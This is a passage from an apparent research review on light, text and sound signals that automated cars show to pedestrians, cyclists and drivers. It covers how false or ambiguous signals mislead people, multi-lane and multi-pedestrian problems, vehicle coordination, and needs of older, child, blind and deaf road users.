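Participants could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart, since they crossed about twice as often when the car was yielding. But flashing headlights made them more likely to cross in both cases. Of the 14 collisions, 11 happened with flashing headlights. That is about 6% of the trials in which a car with flashing headlights did not yield, compared with less than 1% for the other two conditions together. The difference was statistically significant, but five people accounted for all 14 collisions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

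Nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened the first or second time the car failed to yield in that block of trials, so a long series of correct signals had not made people complacent. They probably relied on their knowledge that British drivers often flash their headlights to give way, although the Highway Code does not approve of this use. Over the following trials, participants waited longer before crossing in front of a yielding car with flashing headlights. This made them safer but lost some of the time the signal was meant to save.

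The unexplained light band led to no more crossings than having no signal. But the band in the experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues was brighter, and participants knew what it meant. When that band was wrong, it led about a third of them to step onto the road. These results suggest that a signal misleads people mainly when they understand it, which is also when it is most useful.

### How much a lit signal should count

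How much pedestrians should rely on a signal depends on how often it comes on for vehicles that do not yield. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of 1,000 approaching vehicles yield, and that the signal comes on for 95% of those that yield and either 1% or 20% of those that do not.

| Vehicles | Signal on for 1% of non-yielding vehicles | Signal on for 20% of non-yielding vehicles |
|---|---|---|
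| Yielding, signal on | 475 | 475 |
| Not yielding, signal on | 5 | 100 |
| Share of vehicles with the signal on that yield | 475 of 480 (99%) | 475 of 575 (83%) |

In general, if a share *y* of vehicles yield, and the signal comes on for a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the others, the probability that a vehicle with its signal on is yielding is *yh* / (*yh* + (1 − *y*)*f*). It is lower on roads where fewer vehicles yield. If only 10% do, the two figures in the table fall from 99% to 91% and from 83% to 35%, although the signal is just as accurate.

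In the study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, every car with its light band on yielded until the first false signal. In the 2024 experiment, 80% of the cars with a signal yielded, close to the second case in the table. The signal was wrong often enough for participants to learn within a few trials that they had to check.

Even if 99% of signals were correct, it would not be safe to stop checking. Someone who met ten vehicles with their signals on would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one false signal. If 83% were correct, the chance would be 85%.

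A very reliable signal also gives people little practice at noticing errors, so more of them may follow a false one, but it is still likely to be safer overall. If one signal in 1,000 were false and 36% of people followed it, as they did the first time in Leeds, there would be 36 unsafe steps for every 100,000 signals. If one in ten were false and only 9% of people followed it, there would be 900.

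The same reasoning applies to an unlit signal. In the first case in the table, only 25 of the 520 vehicles with their signals off are yielding, or about 5%. But if only one vehicle in five has a signal, about 45% of the vehicles showing no light are yielding. Pedestrians who take a missing light to mean that a vehicle won't yield may then misjudge ordinary vehicles.

There is some evidence that external signals can lead people to step out unsafely. In a video experiment, *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles* (2023) varied the share of cars that had a front brake lamp. This share affected how willing people were to cross in front of cars without the lamp, including cars that did not yield. Whether they became more or less willing depended on how far away the car was. Eisele (2025), in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*,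 reports that people also differ in how they adapt as signals become more common, so an average effect could hide a group that takes more risks.

### Malfunctions and age

Older pedestrians may be slower to lose trust in a faulty signal. Hensch and colleagues showed 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 people aged 65 to 77 videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h in a car park. Participants imagined wanting to walk across an empty parking space. A steady cyan light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield. The researchers explained both signals but did not warn participants that the signals could fail.

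Participants first watched 18 videos in which the light matched the car's movement. In the next 18 videos, the light was wrong six times. On a seven-point scale, average trust rose from 4.8 at the start to 5.3 after the correct signals, then fell to 4.0 after the block with errors. Participants' sense of safety fell from 5.7 to 4.2. They also said they paid closer attention to the signal after the errors.

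Across the experiment, older participants trusted the signal more than younger ones did, with average ratings of 5.2 and 4.3. The drop in trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, but older participants lowered their ratings of the signal's usefulness less. Hensch and colleagues see this as a tendency towards overreliance and link it to earlier research on a medication aid, in which older users adjusted their trust less after errors. They also suggest that older people may have found it harder to remember how often the signal had failed, since participants rated it only after each block of 18 videos.

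These ratings do not show that older people would step out more often. In three of the six faulty videos, the light wrongly signalled yielding, but the car drove straight past the parking space and would not have hit anyone crossing it. In the other three, the car turned into the space without showing the yielding light. The experiment therefore never paired a false yielding signal with a car about to enter the pedestrian's path, when overreliance is most dangerous.

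A larger online study, *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022), included a false yielding signal. Its 149 participants saw a smaller and a larger automated vehicle in a shared space. When the vehicle did not yield, they felt safer if its light band falsely signalled yielding than if the band was static or absent. This is worrying, although feeling safer does not always lead someone to cross.

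### Whether sparse or rich signals mislead more

None of these experiments shows whether a plain light misleads people more than words or symbols do. To find out, researchers would have to show people both kinds of signal on cars that move the same way, make each signal fail after the same amount of experience, and count how many people step out. In *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021) studied the related question of whether displaying the car's intent helps people calibrate their trust and cross safely. Hensch and colleagues report that trust in that study fell only temporarily after a single malfunction.

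Holländer and colleagues tested richer signals than a light band. Eighteen people in virtual reality met a car that displayed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not. Participants followed the symbol in all 207 trials in which it was correct. Nine of them saw an incorrect symbol in the ninth of their 12 trials, and none of these nine stepped out.

This result does not show that symbols are safer than lights. Only four or five of these nine people saw a green figure on a car that kept going, while the others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped. If each person had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, there would be an 11 to 17% chance that none of four or five people would step out. The car was also travelling at only 30 km/h, and participants seem to have usually waited until it had clearly slowed or stopped. They took an average of 13 seconds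 from the start of a trial to step out, whereas a car that kept its speed would have passed about five seconds after it appeared.

The same experiment suggests that people can quickly forget a false signal. Trust recovered in the next trial, and seven of the nine people who had seen the error later said the car had behaved as they expected.

Lau and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which participants crossed less cautiously in front of an automated vehicle that displayed text. People understand "WALK" at once, so they may rely on it the first time they see it, whereas an unfamiliar light might mislead few people until they have learnt what it means. But flashing headlights, which carry about as little information as a signal can, caused most of the collisions in the 2024 experiment. How well people know a signal may therefore matter more than how much information it contains.

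### Proposed remedies

One way to prevent false signals is to show the signal only while the car is braking. This would have prevented both false signals in the experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, because the car kept its speed both times. Pedestrians would no longer get notice before the braking starts, but they would keep most of the benefit, judging by the results of De Clercq and colleagues.

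However, this rule does not help if the car is braking for something else. Both signals in the 2024 experiment came on when the car began to brake, and people still walked into its path. At the Leeds junction observed in 2017, vehicles slowed for other traffic about twice as often as for the pedestrian. Assuming no vehicle slowed for both, if every vehicle had been fitted with a front brake lamp, only about a third of the lit lamps would have belonged to vehicles slowing for the pedestrian.

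Another proposal is to show what the vehicle is doing instead of telling people that they may cross. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) tested this with videos of a car whose signal meant either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you". Both signals helped people recognise when the car was going to yield. But when the car was slowing for another reason, participants repeatedly took the braking signal to mean that it would yield, so even an accurate signal can lead people to step out unsafely.

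The yielding signal can avoid that mistake by staying off when the car is slowing for traffic, as long as the automated system does not change its decision. When either signal in the 2024 videos stayed off, its absence also helped people notice that the car was not yielding. Pedestrians would get this benefit only if they knew the car had a signal.

*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) proposes basing the signal on the pedestrian's intent, as recognised by the system. This could show fewer signals to people who are not trying to cross. But it also adds a prediction that can be wrong, and it does not guarantee that the car will stop.

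Training could help people interpret signals more carefully. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians that a signal may be meant for someone else, and Holländer and colleagues want manufacturers to agree on common signals. Experience can also teach caution. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which Malaysian drivers, who often see unreliable turn indicators, paid more attention to other vehicles' motion than British drivers did. But signals will save less time for pedestrians who always check the vehicle's motion, and training will not reach everyone.

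Emergency braking could reduce the harm when someone steps out. The car in the Leeds simulator kept going whatever the participant did. A real car travelling at 48 km/h could stop in about 18 m if it reacted in half a second and then braked at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian stepped out one second after a false signal at 38 m, the car would still be about 25 m away and could stop in time. But it would have to detect that pedestrian, and it may have given the false signal because it had detected someone else and not them.

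## What happens when several vehicles or pedestrians are present?

Most experiments with external signals involve one car and one pedestrian. On a busy street, a pedestrian may see signals from several vehicles at once and have to interpret them together. When several people see the same signal, they may not know which of them it is for. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviews 54 papers that raise these problems. Thirty discuss unclear recipients, 15 discuss information overload and 14 discuss safety on multi-lane roads, but only 16 tested signals with several vehicles or several pedestrians.

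Both problems get worse as messages get richer. With several vehicles, this is partly because richer messages take longer to read. If a pedestrian needs 0.3 seconds to take in a lamp and 0.6 seconds to read a word, checking four cars would take 1.2 seconds with lamps and 2.4 seconds with words. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 33 m in 2.4 seconds, so the first signal may be out of date by the time the pedestrian has read the last.

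A more expressive message can also depend on what other vehicles do. "Walk" is correct for the whole street only if the cars in every other lane also yield, while "Braking" describes only the vehicle displaying it and is accurate on a road with any number of lanes. If the cars in each other lane have an independent 50% chance of yielding, "Walk" is correct half the time on a two-lane street and one time in eight on a four-lane street.

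Extra pedestrians have a similar effect. A lamp showing that the car is driving itself is true for everyone who sees it, but a yielding light is true only for the people the car is yielding to. An instruction has to suit everyone who reads it. If it has a 90% chance of suiting any one person, again independently, it has only a 59% chance of suiting all five people waiting at a kerb.

### Dividing attention between vehicles

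People can notice a flashing light from the corner of their eye, but they normally have to look straight at a word to read it. Eisma and colleagues tested this in *Should an external human-machine interface flash or just show text?* (2023) by blurring everything outside a circle around the point where each of 23 participants was looking. Text required longer looks, which may not matter much with one car, but with four, each look at a word takes time away from watching the other three.

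In a test-track study that Tran and colleagues describe in their 2024 review, people missed light patterns because they were looking back and forth between two automated vehicles. For *ALLUSION 2*, Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues (2024) simplified their light from three levels to two, based on what they had learnt in an earlier study, before testing it on several vehicles.

Vehicles could also signal less often, for example only when they are giving way. But participants in another study in the 2024 review preferred vehicles that always signal their intentions. People may want more information from each car than they can comfortably process when many cars signal at once.

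### Two lanes with different messages

*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 45 people as they crossed a multi-lane street without traffic lights in virtual reality. Automated cars came from the left in the two lanes ahead of the participant, at 14.4 km/h and four seconds apart. The cars in each lane had no signal, vehicle-centred text ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"), which made nine combinations across the two lanes. In every trial, the cars in only one lane yielded. Each participant saw all nine combinations twice, once with the near lane yielding and once with the far lane yielding, for 18 trials in total.

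The table compares signals in one lane with signals in both. The safety margin is the time between the pedestrian leaving a near-lane car's path and the car getting there. The mental-load figures are calculated from the statistical model of participants' own ratings.

| Lanes with signals | Wait before crossing | Mental load compared with no signals | Average safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 s | – | 2.6 s |
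| Near lane only | 7.6–8.9 s | 30–36% lower | 1.7–1.8 s |
| Far lane only | 9.1–9.5 s | 17–24% lower | 2.0 s |
| Both | 13.4–15.0 s | 10–16% higher | 1.2–1.9 s |

Signals in one lane helped people decide sooner and with less effort, as in most single-car experiments. When both lanes had signals, people took longer to decide than with no signals, yet left a smaller margin when they crossed. The margin was smallest when one lane had vehicle-centred text and the other had instructions.

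Ye and colleagues conclude that vehicle-centred text is more demanding than instructions. When only the near cars had signals, participants spent 19% of their looking time for those cars on vehicle-centred text and 14% on instructions. They waited longest, at 15.0 seconds, when both lanes had vehicle-centred text. However, when both lanes had the same type of message, participants' ratings of mental load hardly differed between the two types. The ratings were about 14% higher with vehicle-centred text than with no signals, and 16% higher with instructions.

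Signals in the far lane also drew people's eyes away from the near lane. Of the time participants spent looking at cars before crossing, 17% went to the far lane when there were no signals, 34% when the far cars had vehicle-centred text, and 27% when they had instructions. When the near cars had signals too, participants looked more at the far lane if the two lanes used different types of wording. Some of the distraction may therefore come from inconsistency between the signals.

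Pedestrians have reason to look at the far lane, since they cross it next, but a signal that helps with one lane can make the other more dangerous. In the study's model of serious conflicts (safety margins below 1.5 seconds), people who looked more at far-lane cars before crossing had more conflicts in the near lane. Those who looked more at the far cars' signals had fewer conflicts in the far lane.

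### Who was misled

Ye and colleagues counted a person as misled by a yielding car's signal if the time they spent looking at the cars that were not yielding and the time they spent waiting for those cars both fell below set limits. They based these limits on trials in which the yielding cars had no signal, after removing extreme values. The table shows the percentage of the 45 participants who were misled in each combination.

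| Message on non-yielding cars | Near lane yields, "Braking" | Near lane yields, "Walk" | Far lane yields, "Braking" | Far lane yields, "Walk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 42.2% | 11.1% | 53.3% |
| "Driving" | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| "Stop" | 31.1% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 46.7% |

Instructions were most misleading when the yielding car was in the far lane. Across the three combinations, "Walk" misled people in 36% of these trials and "Braking" in 10%. When the near car had no signal, the odds of being misled were about 11 times as high with "Walk" as with "Braking" (β = 2.375, p < 0.001). This mistake is dangerous because the pedestrian has to step in front of the near car first.

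When the near lane yielded, the result depended on whether the far cars had a signal. If they had none, "Walk" was again worse than "Braking", with nearly five times the odds of misleading people (β = 1.578, p < 0.01). If they had either type of text, the order reversed, and the odds with "Walk" were about a tenth of those with "Braking". Over all the near-lane trials, "Walk" misled fewer people than "Braking" (17% compared with 25%), so the experiment does not show that instructions are always more misleading. They seem to be riskiest when they come from a car the pedestrian will not meet first, or when the other lane has no signal to contradict them.

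When the far car displayed "Walk", a near car displaying "Driving" prevented most of the misjudgements, but one displaying "Stop" prevented very few. Some participants may have read "Stop" as a statement that the near car was stopping, an ambiguity that also appeared in earlier studies of wording. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because "Stop" worked well on far cars when the near car displayed "Walk".

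The definition of "misled" may count some good decisions as errors, because someone who understands the traffic quickly will look and wait for less time. At this speed, cars four seconds apart leave a gap of about 2.9 seconds if each is 4.5 m long, and crossing a 3.5 m lane takes about 2.5 seconds, so participants could have walked between cars that were not yielding. But the measure did capture some real danger. After allowing for other factors, people misled by a far car had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane (β = 1.668), and people misled by a near car had more than twice the odds of one in the far lane (β = 0.877).

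The participants were 20 to 28 years old, and 41 of the 45 were postgraduates. It is unclear whether 78% or 22% of them had worked or done research in transport, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The researchers had told them to pay attention to information on the vehicles, which probably made the signals more influential than they would be on a street. All the signals were text in a single colour, so the experiment did not test whether lights would distract or mislead people less. The cars moved at speeds typical of a car park or a very slow street. A pedestrian who made the same mistake in front of a car at 50 km/h would have much less time to recover.

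### When the signal is for someone else

A single car that is yielding to another person can also mislead a pedestrian. Dey, van Vastenhoven and colleagues (2021) tested four designs with two pedestrians in *Towards Scalable eHMIs*. According to the summary in *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), yielding messages that did not specify a recipient made participants more willing to cross, even when the car was stopping for the other person. Plain yielding lights have this weakness as much as text.

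People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to realize that a signal is for them. The 2024 review by Tran and colleagues describes a study of light signals in a shared space, in which most participants noticed the signal but did not assume it was for them, although nobody else was there. This mistake causes delay, while wrongly assuming that a signal is for you can put you in front of a moving car. In another study, an automated vehicle met a pedestrian and the driver of an ordinary car at the same time. Most participants felt that the vehicle was signaling to them when it was giving way to the other person.

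Other pedestrians also influence how people respond to a signal. In observations on public roads, most people crossing in a group did not check the traffic if someone was already on the crosswalk. If the first person misreads a signal, the others may follow without looking at it.

Virtual-reality experiments have found weaker effects. In one, simulated pedestrians who crossed early did not significantly change participants' willingness to cross, though half the participants thought they might have been influenced. In two others, a group that just stood at the kerb did not affect behaviour, though participants in one of them felt safer crossing in a group because they thought the car would detect several people more easily than one. In a 2025 experiment, Alam, Dey and colleagues had 50 people stand beside a second pedestrian in virtual reality to study how that person and an external signal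 affect the feeling of safety when crossing.

### Aimed signals and road projections

A vehicle could avoid some of this confusion by directing its signal at one person. Designers have proposed robotic eyes, lamps that send separate beams to different people, and warning sounds aimed at someone who steps into the road. Another proposal is a disk on the vehicle, visible from every side, with eyes and dots for acknowledging several people or groups.

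To aim a signal, the vehicle has to detect and track each person and decide separately whether to yield to them. People also have to be able to tell which of them it is addressing. Two pedestrians standing close together may be unable to tell which of them a pair of eyes is looking at, and someone else in the group may block their view. Tran and colleagues regard these designs as only partly scalable, because each can address only a limited number of people. They argue that this may be enough for most encounters and that clarity matters more than how many people a design can address. Some of the newer designs had not been formally evaluated by the time of their review.

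Road projections mark a place, so the car does not have to single anyone out. If a line shows where the car will stop, everyone can see whether their own path is in front of the line or beyond it. The car must determine its stopping point in advance and keep to it. The projection must also be visible in sunlight, which caused problems in outdoor trials even for lights mounted on vehicles.

A projected zebra crossing is riskier than a stopping line because it encourages people to cross. In a virtual-reality experiment by Holländer and colleagues, pedestrians spent longer in the first lane when each car projected its own crossing. They started to cross in response to the first car's projection and then had to wait in the road for the second lane to clear.

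### Coordination between vehicles

Connected vehicles could compare their planned movements before any of them signals someone to cross. In the simplest version, a vehicle would show its yielding signal only after vehicles in the other lanes had confirmed that they were stopping too. In a more ambitious version, one vehicle would signal on behalf of all the vehicles on the street.

*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* tested the second version in 2024. Thirty-two people in virtual reality crossed a street with one lane in each direction, where a car in the near lane always yielded. In one condition, each automated car projected its own green zebra crossing after stopping. In another, one car projected a crossing for all of them, which was red while the far lane was unsafe and turned green once traffic there had stopped. The light bands on the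 automated cars also swept in sync, and an animated Wi-Fi symbol showed that the cars were connected. In the third condition, the cars had no signals.

| Signals | Collisions in 96 trials | Start of crossing after the near car began to slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 12.8 s |
| Separate | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Coordinated | 12 | 12.2 s |

The differences in collisions were not significant, so the experiment does not show that coordination made crossing more or less safe. All 29 collisions happened in the far lane. Participants attributed 13 to misjudging the distance or time they needed, partly because of the limits of virtual reality. Another 10 happened because participants expected the vehicles to stop or slow down for them. The simulated cars never braked in an emergency, so there were probably many more collisions than there would be on a street.

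Three of the collisions with separate signals happened because people thought a green crossing applied to the whole street when it covered only the near lane. None of the collisions with coordinated signals happened for this reason. Coordinating the signals therefore seems to have solved the problem it was designed for, but it did not help people judge the speed of cars in the far lane.

The coordinated design also had problems. The red crossing combined an invitation with a warning, and even among the 16 participants who had read about the system beforehand, half were confused by it. Others ignored the colour and crossed. Eleven of the 16 who had received no explanation were unsure what the Wi-Fi symbol meant, and some took its spreading waves as an invitation to cross. Participants felt safer with either type of signal than with none, but their ratings of mental load did not differ significantly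 between the three conditions.

Reading about the system beforehand did not significantly change how safe participants felt with the coordinated design. It did lead some of them to think that if one connected car stopped for a pedestrian, the others should too, and they lost confidence when an automated car in the far lane drove on. *Beyond intent* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) has since explored other visual ways to show that vehicles are connected. But pedestrians may care less about the connection than about whether all the cars will stop.

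Sound raises similar issues. A 2020 study by Colley and colleagues, aimed at helping people with visual impairments, let one vehicle speak for the others, using messages such as "I'm stopping, you can cross". Participants hesitated to trust a message about other vehicles. When two vehicles arrived together and each gave its own message, some participants heard only one message or an echo.

On a real street, coordinated vehicles need a common protocol, a way to choose which of them signals, and protection against delays, lost connections and tampering. They also have to detect ordinary cars, which cannot confirm that they will stop. The 2024 experiment included ordinary cars in the far lane, but the simulation always had advance information about what they would do. If the system cannot determine whether a car will stop, it can keep the crossing red, as it did in the trials where nobody yielded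 in the far lane. This is safer, but in those trials the gaps in the far lane were sometimes long enough to cross, and some people became frustrated or stopped paying attention to a warning that seemed unnecessary.

### Signals on the street or in glasses

In their review, De Winter and Dodou ask who should have the authority to advise pedestrians in connected traffic, and mention the vehicle and a cloud system as candidates. Street infrastructure is another. Holländer and colleagues tested smart kerbs in virtual reality. These kerbs detect approaching cars and use lights to tell pedestrians whether to cross from where they are standing. The Starling Crossing changes its road markings in response to pedestrians, cyclists and traffic.

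Like a pedestrian traffic light, such a system can take account of every lane and gives pedestrians only one signal to read. But its sensors have to cover the whole crossing, including unconnected cars, and someone has to pay for installation, maintenance and repairs. Tran and colleagues suggest putting these systems where they would do the most good, such as places with many pedestrians or a history of crashes.

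Augmented-reality glasses, which add images to the wearer's view of the street, could make it clear whom a message is for because each person would see only their own. The glasses could also combine information from several vehicles into one marked route across the road. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* compares three ways of displaying the responses of several vehicles. According to *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, people in this study wanted both a clear signal to cross and a response from each vehicle. A single combined message is easier to read, but people still seem to want to check it against the individual cars.

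The glasses would need accurate, up-to-date information about the wearer's position and every approaching vehicle. They would also collect data on where people go and what they look at, and they would not help anyone without a pair. *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) studied glasses and light bands in virtual reality, separately and together. In the combined version, everyone can see the vehicle's light, and people with glasses also get a message meant only for them.

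## Which road users need a different signal?

Most experiments on external signals test healthy young adults on foot. Of the publications that Tran and colleagues collected, 424 study pedestrians, 73 study drivers and 51 study cyclists. Only 30 focus on age and 11 on disability. Of the 70 concepts that Dey and colleagues reviewed in 2020, 91% addressed pedestrians and 23% addressed cyclists, but none addressed cyclists alone, according to *Overcoming Critical Interface Design Challenges for Automated Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction* (Al-Taie, 2025).

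Other road users may need a different message, or just the same message in another place or through another sense. A car with a separate signal for every group would confuse all of them, so it matters how many groups one signal can serve.

### One light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested a single minimalist signal on pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. Their 40 participants, aged 21 to 30, took each role in turn in virtual reality, walking as pedestrians, using a steering wheel and pedals as drivers, and riding a stationary bicycle as cyclists. The automated car either had no yielding signal or had a cyan light band on all four sides that blinked when the car yielded. In each role, participants met both versions in a simple scene, in one with people standing nearby and in one where someone crossed their path, which made 18 trials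 each.

With the light, average perceived safety rose from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5. Mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 out of 20. These improvements did not differ significantly between the roles, but the light's effect on behaviour did.

| Role | Encounter | Average perceived safety | Time before entering the road or junction |
|---|---|---|---|
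| Pedestrian | Car stops in the near lane | 1.2 | No significant change with the light |
| Driver | Deadlock at a junction without signs | 1.3 | 15.1 s without the light, 13.8 s with it |
| Cyclist | Car turns right across the cyclist's path | 0.9 | 18.8 s without the light, 20.2 s with it |

In the drivers' encounter, three vehicles were about to turn left, and German priority rules required each to wait for another. Braking cannot resolve this deadlock because every vehicle has already slowed down, but a light that shows which one will give way can.

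It is less clear why the light delayed cyclists. Some participants complained that it came on too late, and cyclists who expected a signal may have waited for it. The simulated bicycle also braked slowly, which could have made people cautious. The effect was small, and a short delay is not necessarily bad when a car is turning across a cyclist's path. But the delay shows that higher ratings for safety and trust do not guarantee that cyclists will pass more quickly.

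Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The car yielded in every trial, so their ratings support this conclusion only for a yielding car and do not show how each group would react if the car kept going. Colley and colleagues also describe the light as unexplained, to test how intuitive it was, but the paper's appendix contains a text telling participants that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross.

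### Cyclists beside and in front of the car

A pedestrian at a crossing usually sees the front of an approaching car. A cyclist may be riding beside the car when it starts to turn, where they can't see a display on the bumper. If a parked van forces the cyclist to move out into the lane, the automated car may be behind them, so they have to look over their shoulder to see any signal.

Cyclists also have less time to read a signal. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024), 37 people cycled past a slow car on a closed path in Delft. They covered 23 m in an average of 5.4 seconds, or about 15 km/h, three times walking speed. At that speed, a cyclist would travel more than 4 m while reading a signal for one second.

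The eye tracker showed that these cyclists switched between looking at the path ahead and at the car, since they also had to steer and keep their balance. They tended to look at the road in front of the car when it was more than about 15 m away, and mainly at the windscreen when it was closer. Berge and colleagues conclude that a cyclist should be able to read an external signal in a single glance. In interviews, most participants wanted to know whether the car was driving itself, and preferred to learn this from the car rather than from a device on their bicycle.

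Al-Taie developed three signals with cyclists and tested them on 20 people in virtual reality. One projected red or green onto the road around the car. Another displayed emojis on the roof. The third was a ring of cyan lights around the car's body that moved together when the car was yielding and apart when it was not. Cyclists did best with the red and green signal. The emojis were yellow and hard to tell apart, and according to the University of Glasgow's *Research casts new light on bike safety* (2024), cyclists felt that reading them kept their eyes off the road for too long. One participant complained of having to look back and work out which way the ring's lights were moving.

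The ring improved once it used colour. The second version glowed cyan while the car drove itself, pulsed slowly in green when the car was yielding and flashed quickly in red when it was not yielding. Another 20 cyclists then met a real car with a hidden driver at a mock roundabout, at a junction, in a narrow passage and while merging in front of it, which was the most demanding manoeuvre. Their average confidence in the car's intentions rose from 2.4 without a signal to about 4.0 with any of the three revised designs, and they ranked the ring first. The trial did not include the road projection because even projectors of more than 11,000 lumens were barely visible in daylight. LED strips low on the bodywork replaced it.

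These results strongly support making the signal visible from the side, but support the colours less well. The researchers showed participants both colours before they set off, and the car yielded every time, so nobody had to respond to a red signal while moving. One participant in the virtual-reality test said that, unlike with a traffic light, no rule applied to a red light on a car, and that the car would react to a cyclist who went ahead. Red and green also have the ambiguity that led other designers to choose cyan. The blinking band tested by Colley and colleagues avoids this problem and, like the coloured ring, does not depend on the direction of an animation.

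To reduce visual clutter, Al-Taie suggests lighting only the side of the car where the cyclist is. This could also keep the ring from misleading cyclists on the other side.

The traffic conditions cyclists are used to may also affect how much they rely on a signal. In a later experiment in Stockholm, Glasgow and Muscat, cyclists used to riding in mixed traffic found messages about the car's intentions sufficient, while those used to more separation from vehicles wanted to check the messages against how the car was driving.

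### Drivers on a narrow road

A driver and an automated car may approach each other on a street where parked cars leave room for only one of them. If both wait or both go, neither gets through. At 30 km/h each, they close a gap of 60 m in 3.6 seconds. By the rule of thumb for comfortable reading, letters would have to be about 35 cm high at that distance, so a light or a large symbol is more practical than text. A spoken message would be of little use to a driver with the windows closed.

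The car's position can often show whether it is yielding, without an added signal. In the narrow passage in Al-Taie's outdoor trial, the car indicated left, steered left and stopped between two obstacles, leaving the way clear. A car that slows down in the middle of the lane is harder to read, because it might be yielding or might not have determined its path. Al-Taie describes Brown and Laurier's study of traffic videos, which found that automated vehicles hesitated at junctions, confusing drivers ahead and frustrating those behind.

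Two studies that Al-Taie reviews suggest that a signal helps drivers. Rettenmaier and colleagues put drivers in a simulated conflict over road space with an automated vehicle. The vehicle displayed icons such as arrows or emojis on its bumper, and every design worked better than no signal. Papakostopoulos and colleagues took drivers to a closed junction, where an experimenter secretly controlled the "automated" car from the passenger seat. Drivers were more confident and drove faster when the car had a strip of lights on its windscreen, but hesitated and kept braking when it didn't.

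On a narrow road, a false yielding signal could bring two vehicles head-on towards each other. Arrows would add to the risk if drivers could not tell whose path the arrows showed.

### Older people and children

Older pedestrians often find it harder to judge an approaching vehicle's speed, so they might gain more from a signal. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* tested this with 20 younger people (average age 25) and 20 older people (average age 67.5). The signal combined pictograms, a projected crosswalk and the words "Please Cross".

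Participants watched the car yield in eight ways, first without the signal and then with it, and rated each manoeuvre from 0 (totally unsafe) to 100 (totally safe). The car braked evenly, mostly early, mostly late or in an emergency stop over 8 m, and stopped either 5 m or 2 m away. Participants also rated the same manoeuvres from inside the car.

Without the signal, older people standing at the kerb rated the emergency stop that ended 5 m away 67 on average, while younger people rated it 51. The older group's rating was 36 points lower inside the car. They evidently recognised harsh braking when they could feel it but had difficulty seeing it from outside. This difficulty is a specific weakness of relying on motion cues, because it leads people to think a manoeuvre is safer than it is.

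Older and younger people's ratings were more alike with the signal. For the emergency stop that ended 2 m away, the gap fell from 15 points to 10, and for the one that ended 5 m away, it was no longer significant. According to the study, this means the signal helped older people judge braking better. That is plausible, but the gap would also shrink if younger people began to rate harsh braking as safer. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone had more of it by the time they saw the signal. Older people's acceptance of automated vehicles rose from 56 to 93 out of 100.

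Nobody had to cross the road, and the car always stopped, so higher acceptance does not establish that older people would be safer. In the experiment on malfunctions, people aged 65 to 77 trusted the signal more than younger participants did, which is a reason for caution. All the older people in the French study also drove regularly, so they may have been fitter than many pedestrians of their age. For slower walkers, the car has to keep waiting until they are clear, whatever signal it shows. At 1 m/s, a person takes 3.5 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane, a second longer than at 1.4 m/s.

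There is little direct evidence on children. Colley and colleagues say that getting children to interpret external signals properly remains a challenge. They chose a light band partly because it needs no language and could therefore serve children, but all their participants were adults.

The main worry is that a child will take a signal as permission to cross. Many children learn to cross when the green figure at a crossing lights up, and a child could easily do the same when a car shows one, even though vehicles in the next lane may not stop. A light that means only "this car is stopping" is less like an instruction, but a parent might well explain it as "the car is letting you go". Tests with adults cannot show whether children would still look for other traffic.

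### People who cannot see or hear the signal

A blind person gets no information from a light or display alone, and a partially sighted person may notice a large light but be unable to read text or a symbol. In a workshop reported in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026), blind people and people with low vision preferred speech to other sounds. In a virtual-reality study that followed, spoken messages with more content reduced their mental load.

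The usual case for minimalist signals assumes that pedestrians can watch the car, which blind people cannot do. For a sighted person, an "I'm stopping" message mostly repeats what the braking shows. A blind person can listen to the tyres and motor, but these become quieter as the car slows, and silence could mean that the car has stopped or that it was never there. A useful message may therefore have to include information that sighted people can see, such as which car is signalling and whether it has stopped completely.

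Deaf people can see a light band, but the absence of a driver may affect them more than it affects other pedestrians. Xu and colleagues cite a field study in which deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians deliberately sought eye contact with drivers and used gestures to make them slow down. Their own virtual reality experiment had 32 participants, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. The car had no visual signal, a light, a light with text, or a light with a symbol. They tested each of these with and without speech.

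Both the visual signals and the speech increased trust and perceived safety, but only the visual signals led people to step into the road sooner. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants spent more time looking at the car than hearing participants did. A brief visual signal would suit them poorly if they are also watching for traffic that others can hear.

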